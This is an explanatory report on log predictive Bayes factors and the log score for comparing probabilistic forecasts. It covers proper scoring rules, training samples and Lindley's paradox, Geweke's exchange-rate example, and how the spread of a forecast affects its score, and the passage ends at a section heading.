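# Log predictive Bayes factors for comparing probabilistic forecasts

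## Probabilistic forecasts and the log score

A log predictive Bayes factor compares two probabilistic forecasters, each of whom states in advance how probable the various outcomes are. It is the sum, over a run of forecasts, of the differences between the log probability densities the two forecasters gave to the actual outcomes. Each difference favors the forecaster who gave the outcome the higher density. The measure comes from Bayesian statistics, which expresses uncertainty about unknown quantities as probability. Most users of the measure are economists, who apply it to models of inflation, output, interest rates and asset returns.

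### Point forecasts and predictive densities

A point forecast is a single number. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), a regular poll of economists by a regional bank of the US central bank, the panel expected consumer prices to rise during that quarter at an annual rate of 6.0 percent. In the previous survey, the panel had forecast 2.7 percent for the same quarter. The revision of 3.3 points looks like a serious miss, but we can't judge how serious from the earlier forecast alone, because it doesn't show whether the economists had thought 6.0 percent almost impossible or just unlikely.

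A predictive density is the probability density that a forecaster gives to each possible future value, using only the data available when the forecast is made. Suppose two forecasters both used a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on 2.7 percent, one with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the other with a standard deviation of 2. Their point forecasts are identical, but the chance of 6.0 percent or more is about one in 2,000 under the narrow density and about one in 20 under the wide one.

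The height of a density is probability per percentage point, so multiplying it by the width of a short interval gives the approximate probability of that interval. The narrow density has a height of 0.40 at its centre, so it gives inflation roughly a 4 percent chance of landing in a band a tenth of a point wide there. Because the height is not itself a probability, it can be well above 1 for a very concentrated forecast.

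Central banks publish forecasts of this kind. Liberty Street Economics' *The New York Fed DSGE Model Forecast* (2026) gives the June 2026 output of a model of the whole US economy that New York Fed staff maintain. For inflation over 2026, excluding food and energy, the mean forecast was 3.1 percent, with a 68 percent band from 2.5 to 3.7. In March the mean had been 2.5 percent and the band 1.6 to 3.3. The June mean lies inside the March band, so the March distribution had already given a fair amount of probability to inflation of about that size, which the two means alone would not show.

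### How a Bayesian model makes its predictive density

A statistical model of inflation has parameters whose true values are unknown. In a simple autoregression, which predicts a variable from its own past, the parameters are the average level of inflation, a coefficient that determines how quickly inflation returns to that level, and the size of a typical shock. One way to forecast is to estimate each parameter once and treat the estimates as exact.

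Bayesian forecasters instead keep a whole distribution over the parameters, the posterior distribution, which represents what the model has learned from past data. In practice a computer delivers it as posterior draws: simulated parameter values, usually several thousand or tens of thousands of them, with the more plausible values turning up more often. Each draw implies its own density for future inflation. The model's predictive density is the average of them all:

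$$p(y_{t+h}\mid y_{1:t})=\int p(y_{t+h}\mid\theta,y_{1:t})\,p(\theta\mid y_{1:t})\,d\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p(y_{t+h}\mid\theta_i,y_{1:t})$$

Here $y_{1:t}$ is the data up to period $t$, $h$ is the forecast horizon in periods, $\theta$ denotes the parameters, and $\theta_i$ is one of their $M$ draws. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, call the average on the right the mixture-of-parameters estimator. It requires a formula for each draw's density, which some models lack.

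An example with three draws shows how averaging accounts for parameter uncertainty. Suppose the draws imply mean inflation of 2.2, 2.7 and 3.2 percent, each with a shock of standard deviation 1. A forecaster who uses only the middle value gives 6.0 percent a density of 0.0017. The average over the three draws gives it 0.0033, nearly twice as much, because the density is much higher under the draw with the highest mean. The standard deviation also rises from 1 to about 1.08, because the average adds the variance of the three means to the variance of the shocks. As data accumulate, the draws move closer together and this extra width shrinks.

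*Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars* (2026) distinguishes Bayesian from frequentist forecasting by the fact that the Bayesian predictive density does not depend on any particular parameter value. Averaging over parameter draws does not correct a model with the wrong form, however, because every draw comes from the same model. If the model assumes constant volatility when volatility in fact changes, for example, all of the draws share that error, and only a comparison with outcomes can reveal it.

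### The recursive forecasting exercise

Waiting for decades of new outcomes is impractical, so researchers replay the past. They split the historical record into a training sample, which serves only to estimate the models, and a later evaluation sample, on which they score the forecasts. Then they go through the evaluation sample one period at a time:

1. Estimate each model on the data up to period $t$.
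2. Compute its predictive density for period $t+h$.
3. Look up what happened in period $t+h$ and score the density against it.
4. Add one period to the estimation data and start again.

*Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) is a typical case of forecasting with an expanding window. It first estimates its models on data from 1960 to 1999 and forecasts up to four quarters ahead. It then adds a quarter to the estimation window, re-estimates the models and forecasts again, repeating this until the data run out.

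The evaluation sample in such exercises is often short. In *Forecasting euro area inflation using a huge panel of survey expectations* (2022), the training sample runs from January 2002 to December 2010 and the evaluation sample ends in December 2020, which leaves 120 months. *Forecasting US Inflation Using Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2022) has an unusually long evaluation sample of 167 quarters from 1980 to 2021. *Minnesota BART* (2025), which forecasts with combinations of regression trees, uses 160 observations for training and scores the last 56. With so few outcomes, a few unusual periods can strongly affect the results.

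The forecasts being compared need not come from Bayesian models. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) compares Bayesian models, a rule that expects no change from the latest figure, and a random forest (a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees). All of them use the same expanding window and produce forecast distributions up to 12 months ahead.

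The replay only imitates real forecasting. Statistical agencies revise figures such as GDP for years, so a strict exercise has to use the figures as they stood on each forecast date. The researcher also chose the candidate models with hindsight. Somebody who adds heavy tails to a model today knows about the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic, even if the first estimation window ends in 1999.

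### The log score

Step 3 needs a way to turn a density and an outcome into a number. The predictive likelihood is the height of the predictive density at the value that later occurred, and the log score is its natural logarithm:

$$\text{log score}=\ln p(y_{t+h}\mid y_{1:t})$$

In the earlier example of the two inflation forecasters, suppose inflation came in at 6.0 percent. The narrow density at that value is 0.0017, which gives a log score of −6.4, and the wide density is 0.051, which gives a log score of −3.0. The wide forecast leads by about 3.4. If inflation had been exactly 2.7 percent, the narrow forecast would have led by 0.7.

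In this report, higher scores are better and all logarithms are natural, so scores are measured in nats. A lead of 1 nat means that the outcome was about 2.7 times as probable under the leading forecast. Sign conventions differ in the literature. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards to be maximized. Krüger and colleagues negate the score and look for the lowest value, and according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, most recent work does the same. Names also vary. "Log predictive likelihood" and "log predictive density score" usually mean the log score or its sum over the evaluation sample, and meteorologists use the term "ignorance score".

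Logarithms are useful here because the probabilities for a sequence of outcomes multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. A single log score means little by itself because it depends on the units of the outcome. If an economist records inflation as 0.027 instead of 2.7 percent, every density becomes 100 times as high and every log score rises by 4.6. The change is the same for all forecasters, so it cancels in the difference between two forecasters' scores. The log predictive Bayes factor is such a difference, with a benchmark model as one of the forecasters.

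The log score is also local, meaning that it depends on the predictive density only at the observed outcome. It does not depend on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability over other values. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 result by the statistician José Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, any local score that rewards honest reporting must be a multiple of the log score plus a term that the forecast cannot affect.

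### Proper scoring rules

What "rewards honest reporting" means is easiest to see with two outcomes. Suppose a forecaster believes that inflation will exceed 3 percent next quarter with probability 0.7. She announces some probability $r$, and her score is $\ln r$ if inflation does exceed 3 percent and $\ln(1-r)$ if it does not. Her expected score, by her own beliefs, is

$$0.7\ln r+0.3\ln(1-r).$$

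The slope of this expression is $0.7/r-0.3/(1-r)$, which is positive when $r$ is below 0.7, zero at 0.7 and negative above. The expression is therefore largest when she announces the probability she believes, 0.7.

A rule that looks just as reasonable as the logarithm pays her $r$ if the event happens and $1-r$ if it does not. Her expected payment is then $0.3+0.4r$, which is largest at $r=1$, so she does best by claiming to be certain that the event will happen.

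| Announced probability | Expected log score | Expected score under the linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 (her belief) | −0.611 | 0.580 |
| 0.90 | −0.765 | 0.660 |
| 0.99 | −1.389 | 0.696 |

A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true distribution, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The log score is strictly proper, for densities as well as for simple events, and the expected loss from reporting a different distribution (0.154 in the table for an announcement of 0.9) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The linear rule is not proper for densities either. Gneiting and Raftery show that a uniform density over a narrow interval can have a higher expected score under it than the true normal density. They find a similar fault in the squared error of the forecast mean plus the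 forecast variance, which some statisticians have used to choose between models. The forecast that does best under this criterion puts all its probability on a single point.

Propriety matters even when no forecaster has a motive to misreport, as with a regression model, because researchers choose models by their scores. Under an improper rule, the true distribution can score worse on average than a false one. A proper rule prevents this, at least over a long enough run. Propriety guarantees less when every candidate is wrong, as is surely the case in economics. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can then rank the same forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the forecaster with the best log score may not be the best under another proper rule.

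I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in *Rational Decisions* (1952) as a method "for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates", and he noted a link with information theory. Glenn Brier had already devised a squared-error rule for probability forecasts in 1950, which forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of propriety to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. The word "proper" apparently comes from Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

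### Calibration, sharpness, the PIT and the CRPS

The log score combines several qualities of a forecast into one number. One of these is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over the whole distribution. If a forecaster of inflation is calibrated, inflation falls below the 10th percentile of her forecasts about 10 percent of the time, and likewise for every other percentile.

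Sharpness is how concentrated a predictive density is, and does not depend on the outcome. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) argue that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest distributions that are still calibrated.

The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome. For inflation of 6.0 percent, it is 0.9995 under the narrow forecast above and 0.95 under the wide one. Over many periods, a calibrated forecaster's PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a histogram with a pile-up at either end suggests miscalibration.

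The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is another strictly proper score (for distributions with a finite mean). It compares the whole cumulative distribution $F$ with the outcome $y$:

$$\text{CRPS}=-\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\big)^2\,dx$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}$ is 0 when $x$ is below the outcome $y$ and 1 otherwise, so the score is best when $F$ rises steeply near $y$. Unlike the log score, it improves when a forecast puts probability close to $y$, even if not exactly at $y$, which is why some forecasters prefer it.

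## How the log predictive Bayes factor is defined

### From the Bayes factor to one-step forecasts

Bayesian statisticians compare two models by how probable each of them made the observed data. A model's parameters are unknown, so the statistician first chooses a prior distribution, which represents what she believes about them before seeing any data. Averaging the probability density of the data over the prior gives the model's marginal likelihood:

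$$p(y_{1:T}\mid A)=\int p(y_{1:T}\mid\theta,A)\,p(\theta\mid A)\,d\theta$$

Here $A$ is the model and $y_{1:T}$ is the whole data set. The Bayes factor for model $A$ against model $B$ is the ratio of their marginal likelihoods, and it converts the odds between the models before the data into the odds afterwards:

$$\frac{p(A\mid y_{1:T})}{p(B\mid y_{1:T})}=\frac{p(y_{1:T}\mid A)}{p(y_{1:T}\mid B)}\times\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}$$

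If someone initially thought $B$ twice as plausible as $A$ and the Bayes factor is 10 in favor of $A$, they now think $A$ five times as plausible as $B$.

Forecasting doesn't appear in these formulas, which treat the data as a single block. It comes in through the ordinary rule that the probability of two things happening is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Applying this rule one observation at a time gives

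$$p(y_{1:T}\mid A)=p(y_1\mid A)\,p(y_2\mid y_1,A)\cdots p(y_T\mid y_{1:T-1},A)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},A).$$

Every factor is a one-step-ahead predictive density at the value that occurred. To check this for the second factor, divide the joint density of the first two observations by the density of the first (leaving out the $A$):

$$p(y_2\mid y_1)=\int p(y_2\mid\theta,y_1)\,\frac{p(y_1\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(y_1)}\,d\theta=\int p(y_2\mid\theta,y_1)\,p(\theta\mid y_1)\,d\theta$$

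By Bayes' rule, the fraction in the middle is the posterior distribution after one observation, so the result is the posterior average that defines a Bayesian forecast.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads, $\theta$, is unknown and its prior is uniform between 0 and 1. The model assigns probability 1/2 to heads on the first toss, 2/3 to heads after one head, and 1/4 to tails after two heads. The sequence heads, heads, tails therefore has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Averaging $\theta^2(1-\theta)$ directly over the prior also gives 1/12.

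Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln p(y_{1:T}\mid A)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},A)$$

The log marginal likelihood is the total log score of a forecaster who starts with only a prior and updates it after every outcome. The log of an ordinary Bayes factor is the difference between two such totals.

### Leaving out the training sample

The log predictive Bayes factor (LPBF) is the same difference without the first $t_0$ terms, which belong to the training sample. With $A$ as the candidate and $B$ as the benchmark, the contribution of a single period is

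$$d_t=\ln p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},A)-\ln p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},B),$$

and the LPBF and its average per period are

$$\text{LPBF}=\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{T}d_t,\qquad \overline{d}=\frac{\text{LPBF}}{T-t_0}.$$

The average puts evaluation samples of different lengths on the same scale, and within one sample it ranks the models in the same order as the sum. Updating the odds between the models requires the sum.

The full sum and the training sum are both log marginal likelihoods, so a model's total log score over the evaluation sample is the log marginal likelihood of all the data minus that of the training data. Gustafsson and Villani (2026) use this identity to compute the total in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, but most researchers estimate each period's term separately from posterior draws.

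Pajor, Osiewalski and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian ex Post Evaluation of Recursive Multi-Step-Ahead Density Prediction*, write the full Bayes factor as the product of a training-sample Bayes factor and a predictive one. The predictive Bayes factor updates the odds that hold at the end of the training sample. Presenting the exponential of the LPBF as the odds between two models therefore assumes even odds at that date and ignores any evidence in the training data about which model is better. The link to a Bayes factor also holds only for one-step-ahead forecasts. Economists often add up log scores at longer horizons in the same way, but Pajor and colleagues point out that such a sum has no direct Bayesian interpretation.

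### A five-quarter example

Suppose two forecasters, a candidate and a benchmark, predict quarterly inflation with normal distributions. The candidate's standard deviation is always 0.5 percentage points and the benchmark's is always 1. Their means change as new data arrive, and we give the two forecasters even prior odds.

| Quarter | Outcome (%) | Candidate mean | Benchmark mean | Candidate density | Benchmark density | Difference in log scores | Cumulative LPBF | Odds for candidate |
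|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.782 | 0.352 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.666 | 0.312 | 0.76 | 1.56 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.027 | 0.111 | −1.41 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.737 | 0.333 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.782 | 0.381 | 0.72 | 1.66 | 5.3 |

In the first quarter, the candidate gave the outcome a density of 0.782 and the benchmark gave it 0.352. The ratio is 2.2, and its natural logarithm is 0.80. Each later quarter adds its own log ratio to the running total, and the exponential of the total is the odds in favor of the candidate, assuming even odds at the start. After five quarters these odds are 5.3 to 1, so the candidate has an 84 percent probability of being true if one of the two models must be true. Somebody who began with odds of 4 to 1 against the candidate would end with odds of about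 1.3 to 1 in its favor.

The candidate lost nearly all of its lead in the third quarter. Its mean was closer to the outcome than the benchmark's, but its distribution was so narrow that it gave very little density to an outcome 1.3 points from the mean. Over the five quarters the average difference is 0.33 nats, so the candidate's density at the outcome was about 1.4 times the benchmark's, as a geometric mean.

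In economics, it is hard to believe that either model is exactly true. The odds then can't be taken literally, but the total still shows which forecaster assigned higher density to the observed outcomes overall. In 1984, the statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging models by such a running record of forecasts. He called the approach "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential".

### Lindley's paradox and the early terms

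The first few terms of the full sum depend heavily on the prior. Suppose each outcome is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The benchmark fixes the mean at zero, and the candidate estimates it using a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation $s$. Before any data arrive, the candidate's forecast is normal with mean zero and variance $1+s^2$. Let the first outcome be 1.

| Candidate's prior standard deviation | Density given to the first outcome | First difference in log scores |
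|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.220 | −0.10 |
| 100 | 0.0040 | −4.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.00040 | −6.4 |

A statistician who knows little about the mean might choose a prior standard deviation of 100 or 1,000. The choice hardly affects estimation, since in both cases the posterior after one observation is almost exactly normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The forecasts from the second period onwards are also practically identical. But the first term of the log predictive Bayes factor differs by 2.3 nats, and every further tenfold widening of the prior shifts it another 2.3 nats against the candidate.

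As the prior becomes infinitely wide, the Bayes factor goes to zero, which favors the benchmark whatever the data are. This is Lindley's paradox, which the statistician Dennis Lindley published in 1957. Dropping the first term removes almost all of the problem in this example. Models with more parameters need longer training samples, because one observation has too little information to replace a vague prior on 50 coefficients.

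Fong and Holmes (2019) show the same effect in a regression simulation in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*. They generated 100 observations from a straight line with a slope of 0.5 plus noise, and compared the correct straight-line model with a model that has only a constant. They varied the prior variance of the slope and measured each model's score with and without a training phase. For the scores with training, they averaged over a million random splits of the data and scaled the results up to the full sample size. The table gives the straight-line model's lead in nats.

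| Prior variance of the slope | All terms | After training on 10% of the data | After training on 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.25 | 3.41 | 3.66 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 3.03 | 3.55 |
| 10,000 | −1.99 | 2.89 | 3.53 |

With the vaguest prior, the full marginal likelihood favors the wrong model. Training on ten observations is enough to correct this, and after 50 the prior makes hardly any difference.

One disadvantage of using a training sample is that the researcher must choose its length, and two people who choose differently will report different LPBFs for the same models and data. Fong and Holmes suggest training on half of the data, on a tenth, or on ten observations per parameter if that is less than a tenth. A long training sample also leaves fewer outcomes to score. And if the prior contains real knowledge, for example from a similar country, that knowledge is most useful in the early forecasts,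 which the LPBF doesn't score. Gustafsson and Villani take the practical view that nobody can carefully specify a detailed prior for a complex model with very many parameters, so the comparison shouldn't depend on a badly chosen part of the prior.

### Geweke's predictive Bayes factor

The economist John Geweke (1994), in *Bayesian Comparison of Econometric Models*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, defined the predictive likelihood of a block of later observations given the earlier ones, which serve as a training sample. He defined the predictive Bayes factor as the ratio of two models' predictive likelihoods. The log predictive Bayes factor (LPBF) is the logarithm of that ratio.

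Geweke noted that economists usually look at all their data before settling on a model. This can be sensible, since it avoids spending effort on clearly hopeless models, but even careful researchers can end up with a model that suits the peculiarities of their sample. Scoring the model on the same sample then counts the data twice. Geweke concluded that the data used to build a model belong with its prior, and that the comparison should use only observations that arrived afterwards. In his view, predictive odds ratios on those observations are "the only practical and fair arbiters between models". He called the distribution that the researcher writes down at the beginning the "protoprior". It can be improper, meaning it doesn't integrate to one, because the training data will normally turn it into a proper distribution.

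He tried the method on 3,010 daily values of the exchange rate between the US and Canadian dollars. He compared a GARCH model, in which today's volatility is an exact function of past volatility and past returns, with a stochastic volatility model, in which volatility also has its own random shocks. The training sample was the 757 observations from 1975 to 1977, and the evaluation ran from January 1978 to November 1986.

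Over the first month of evaluation, the log predictive Bayes factor was 2.05 in favor of stochastic volatility, or odds of about 7.8 to 1. The second month contributed −0.48, which cut the odds to 4.8 to 1. By the end, the total had reached 35.17. Four months accounted for nearly two-thirds of it, and most of the gain in those months came from single days on which the exchange rate jumped. On October 27, 1978, for instance, the rate moved by almost 1 percent, about five times a typical movement in the preceding weeks. The stochastic volatility model gave that movement 525 times the density that GARCH did. Unlike the total, the monthly breakdown shows that the models differed mainly in how they handled sudden jumps, and that GARCH did slightly better in some months of sustained turbulence.

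Geweke also checked how much the protoprior affected forecasts based on more than seven years of data. He changed it in several ways for each model and recomputed the predictive likelihood for one month in 1982. Only a much tighter prior on the average return made a detectable difference. In the GARCH model, it lowered the predictive likelihood by about 6 percent, or 0.06 nats on the log scale, which is negligible compared with 35 nats.

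However, the example doesn't meet his own standard. Tim Bollerslev published GARCH in 1986, at the end of the evaluation sample, and other researchers had already fitted the stochastic volatility model to the same exchange-rate data. A training sample reduces the prior's influence on the comparison, but it doesn't prevent this kind of hindsight.

### The marginal likelihood as cross-validation

Outside Bayesian statistics, researchers commonly compare models by cross-validation. They hold out some observations, fit the model to the rest, score its predictions of the held-out ones, and repeat with other choices of what to hold out. Fong and Holmes proved that the log marginal likelihood is a sum of average cross-validation scores, with one term for each possible number of held-out observations, from one to all of them. Each term is the average log score over all ways of choosing which observations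 to hold out.

The three coin tosses, heads, heads and tails, can confirm it.

| Tosses held out | Average log score of a held-out toss |
|---|---|
| All three | −0.693 |
| Two | −0.868 |
| One | −0.924 |
| Sum | −2.485 |

The sum is the logarithm of 1/12, the probability found earlier. It is sensitive to the prior because the first row holds out all the tosses, so the forecasts there depend on the prior alone. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019), a review of the field, calls it "a bit odd" to count validation sets as large as the whole data set. Fong and Holmes propose leaving out the rows with little or no training data, the cross-validation counterpart of dropping the first $t_0$ terms.

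Fong and Holmes also prove that, within a broad class of scores, only the log of the posterior predictive density is coherent, meaning that its total is the same for any order or grouping of the data. Coin tosses are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information, so it shouldn't affect the total score. If tails comes first, the forecast probabilities of the outcomes are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Their product is 1/12, the same as when tails comes last, so the total log score doesn't change. Squared error does depend on the order, since the squared gaps between 1 and the probability given to each outcome add up to 0.924 when tails comes last and 0.944 when it comes first.

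The result is less compelling for the main users of the LPBF, who forecast time series. Inflation figures, for example, are not exchangeable, and forecasters care about only one order, from past to future. Leaving the training sample out of the sum also weakens the property, because the total then depends on which observations were used for training, though not on the order of the rest. For time series, the stronger argument for the log score is the chain rule, which holds for any data and makes the sum of one-step scores the logarithm of a joint density.

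### Changing the units or the scale

A change of units cancels out of the difference between two forecasters' log scores, and so does any other smooth one-to-one transformation of the outcome, such as taking logarithms. If $z=g(y)$, the density of $z$ is the density of $y$ divided by the slope of $g$ (in absolute value), and the log score becomes

$$\ln p_Z(z)=\ln p_Y(y)-\ln|g'(y)|.$$

The last term depends on the outcome and the transformation but not on the forecast, so it is the same for both models and cancels in $d_t$.

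Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, gives wind as an example, since wind power varies with the cube of wind speed. At a speed of 10 the slope of the cube is 300, so scoring power instead of speed lowers every forecaster's log score by 5.7, and no comparison changes. CRPS comparisons can change. Du constructed two forecasts for which the one with the better CRPS changes at a speed of 11.5 when the forecasts are for speed, but at about 11.9 when the same forecasts are for power. Between those two speeds, which forecast has the better CRPS depends on whether we score speed or power.

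Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, found that taking logarithms of case numbers changed the rankings of European COVID-19 forecasts under a close relative of the CRPS. They recommend such transformations as a way to choose what an evaluation emphasizes, for instance growth rates instead of large absolute errors. The choice of scale doesn't affect comparisons under the log score, as they note, so an epidemiologist can't use it to give more weight to the outbreaks that matter most to her.

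The cancellation works only if both densities refer to the same variable. Suppose one model forecasts quarterly log growth in prices and another forecasts the same growth at an annual rate in percent, which is 400 times as large. Comparing their raw log scores would spuriously favor the first model by about 6 nats every quarter. The transformation must also be one-to-one. Squaring a stock return discards its sign, so a model that predicted the sign well would lose that advantage.

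### Names for the same quantity

These sums have several names in the literature, and the names don't always refer to a comparison. The usual reference is Geweke and Amisano (2010), *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns*, which compares five models of daily S&P 500 returns by their predictive likelihoods.

The log predictive density score (LPDS) and the log predictive likelihood (LPL) normally describe a single model, with no benchmark subtracted. Gustafsson and Villani use LPDS this way, as does *Achieving Shrinkage in a Time-Varying Parameter Model Framework* (2016), which compares different priors for the same model. The difference between two LPDS values is an LPBF. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* reports tests on the negative LPL, so lower values are better. In *Density Forecasts in Panel Data Models*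 (2018), the "log predictive score" is an average over many individual units at one date instead of a sum over time.

A log predictive density ratio (LPDR) already compares two forecasts, but its sign convention varies between papers. *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* (2025), a study of exchange-rate forecasts, subtracts the benchmark's total log predictive density from the candidate's and notes that the result can be viewed as a log predictive Bayes factor. *Multivariate Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2017) puts its own method in the denominator, so negative values favor that method. *Bayesian Computation in Dynamic Latent Factor Models* (2020) also presents an increasingly negative LPDR as evidence for its preferred model, and reserves the term "Bayes factor" for one-step-ahead forecasts.

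## How spread and tail shape change the score

The log score depends only on the height of the predictive density at the outcome. It can still penalize a badly shaped forecast because the total area under the density is always one, so putting more probability in one place leaves less for others.

Suppose a forecaster of inflation uses a normal distribution centred on 2 percent with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Worried about a collapse in prices, she then moves 10 percent of her probability to a separate hump around −6 percent. Her density near 2 percent is now 0.9 times what it was, so her log score is 0.105 nats lower in every ordinary quarter (ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105), or 4.2 nats lower over ten years of such quarters. Moving the hump to −60 percent would lower her score by the same amount, because the score in an ordinary quarter depends only on how much probability she has left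 near the outcome.

### The Kullback–Leibler divergence

Suppose outcomes come from a true density $p$ and a forecaster announces $q$. Her expected loss per period, compared with someone who announces $p$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{KL}(p,q)=\int p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,dy$$

It is never negative, and the proof relies on the area of one. For any positive number $x$, $\ln x$ is at most $x-1$, so

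$$-\text{KL}(p,q)=\int p\,\ln\frac{q}{p}\,dy\;\le\;\int p\left(\frac{q}{p}-1\right)dy=\int q\,dy-\int p\,dy=1-1=0.$$

If a forecaster could announce a function that integrates to 2, she could announce twice the true density and gain 0.69 nats over it in every period.

Nobody knows the true density of inflation, but a comparison of two forecasts doesn't require it. A forecast's expected log score is the expected log score of the truth minus the forecast's divergence from the truth. When we subtract one forecast's expected score from another's, the first part cancels:

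$$E(d_t)=\text{KL}(p,q_{\text{benchmark}})-\text{KL}(p,q_{\text{candidate}})$$

The LPBF divided by the number of periods estimates how much closer the candidate is to the true distribution than the benchmark is, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### The width of a normal forecast

For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log score has three parts:

$$\ln p(y)=-0.919-\ln\sigma-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

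The constant is the same for every normal forecast. The term $\ln\sigma$ penalizes width, whatever the outcome. The last term penalizes the error, measured in units of the stated standard deviation. Widening the forecast raises the width penalty and lowers the error penalty. If the forecaster's squared errors average $v$, the best compromise is $\sigma^2=v$, a standard deviation equal to the typical size of her errors.

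Now let the truth be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the forecast have the right mean but a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average squared outcome is 1, so the true density has an expected log score of $-0.919-\tfrac12$ and the forecast has one of $-0.919-\ln\sigma-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}$. The difference is the divergence:

$$\text{KL}=\ln\sigma+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{1}{2}$$

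| Stated standard deviation | Width penalty | Error penalty | Expected loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 2.000 | 0.807 |
| 0.75 | −0.288 | 0.889 | 0.101 |
| 1 (true) | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.223 | 0.320 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.125 | 0.318 |

A forecast with half the true standard deviation loses more than twice as much as one with twice the true value. A standard deviation that is 10 percent too large or too small loses only about 0.01 nats per period. A forecast with the right standard deviation and a mean that is wrong by $m$ standard deviations loses $m^2/2$ nats, so doubling the standard deviation loses as much as getting the mean wrong by 0.8 standard deviations.

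These are averages, and the better forecast does not win every period. The correct forecast beats the one with a standard deviation of 2 when

$$\ln 2>\frac{y^2}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{4}\right),$$

that is, when the outcome is within about 1.36 of zero. This happens 83 percent of the time. The overconfident forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.5, beats the correct one whenever the outcome is within 0.68 of zero, which happens half the time. Its wins are worth at most 0.69 nats each, however, while an outcome of 2 costs it 5.3. Over 40 quarters, it would win about 20 of them and still expect to finish 32 nats behind.

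A forecaster with worse point forecasts can also score higher. Suppose Anna's errors have a standard deviation of 1 but she states 0.5, while Ben's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 and he states 1.5. Ben's expected log score is 0.40 nats per period higher than Anna's.

### A model that was too uncertain

Overly wide forecast distributions seem to have decided one comparison at the Reserve Bank of Australia. In *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria*, Gerard and Nimark (2008) used 13 model specifications to jointly forecast Australian output growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate. Twelve were statistical, mostly variants of the vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts several variables from the past values of all of them. The other was a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which derives its equations from economic theory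 about households and firms.

They estimated the models on data from 1992 to 2000 and scored forecasts up to 2007, adding one quarter's data at a time. They gave each model a weight proportional to the exponential of its total log score. For forecasts one quarter ahead, a VAR with three lags had a weight of 0.30 and a Bayesian VAR with two lags had 0.25. The DSGE model's weight rounded to zero at this horizon and every longer one.

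Gerard and Nimark trace this result to the DSGE model's densities, which were much too wide. Too many outcomes fell near the centre of its forecasts, so its PIT values piled up in the middle of the histogram. As the table above shows, a standard deviation of twice the right size lowers the log score by 0.318 nats per forecast, or 8.6 nats over the 27 one-quarter forecasts. That reduces a model's weight by a factor of about 5,400, even if its means are perfect and the excess width affects only one variable.

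They suggest that the theory behind the DSGE model imposed restrictions that did not fit the data, so the estimation needed large shocks to account for the data, and these shocks widened the forecasts. They also re-estimated this model only once a year to save computing time, which may have hurt it a little. Predictive likelihood measures accuracy relative to the variance that a model implies, so it can rank models quite differently than point forecast errors do. Other researchers had found the point forecasts of DSGE models relatively accurate.

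### Volatility that changes over time

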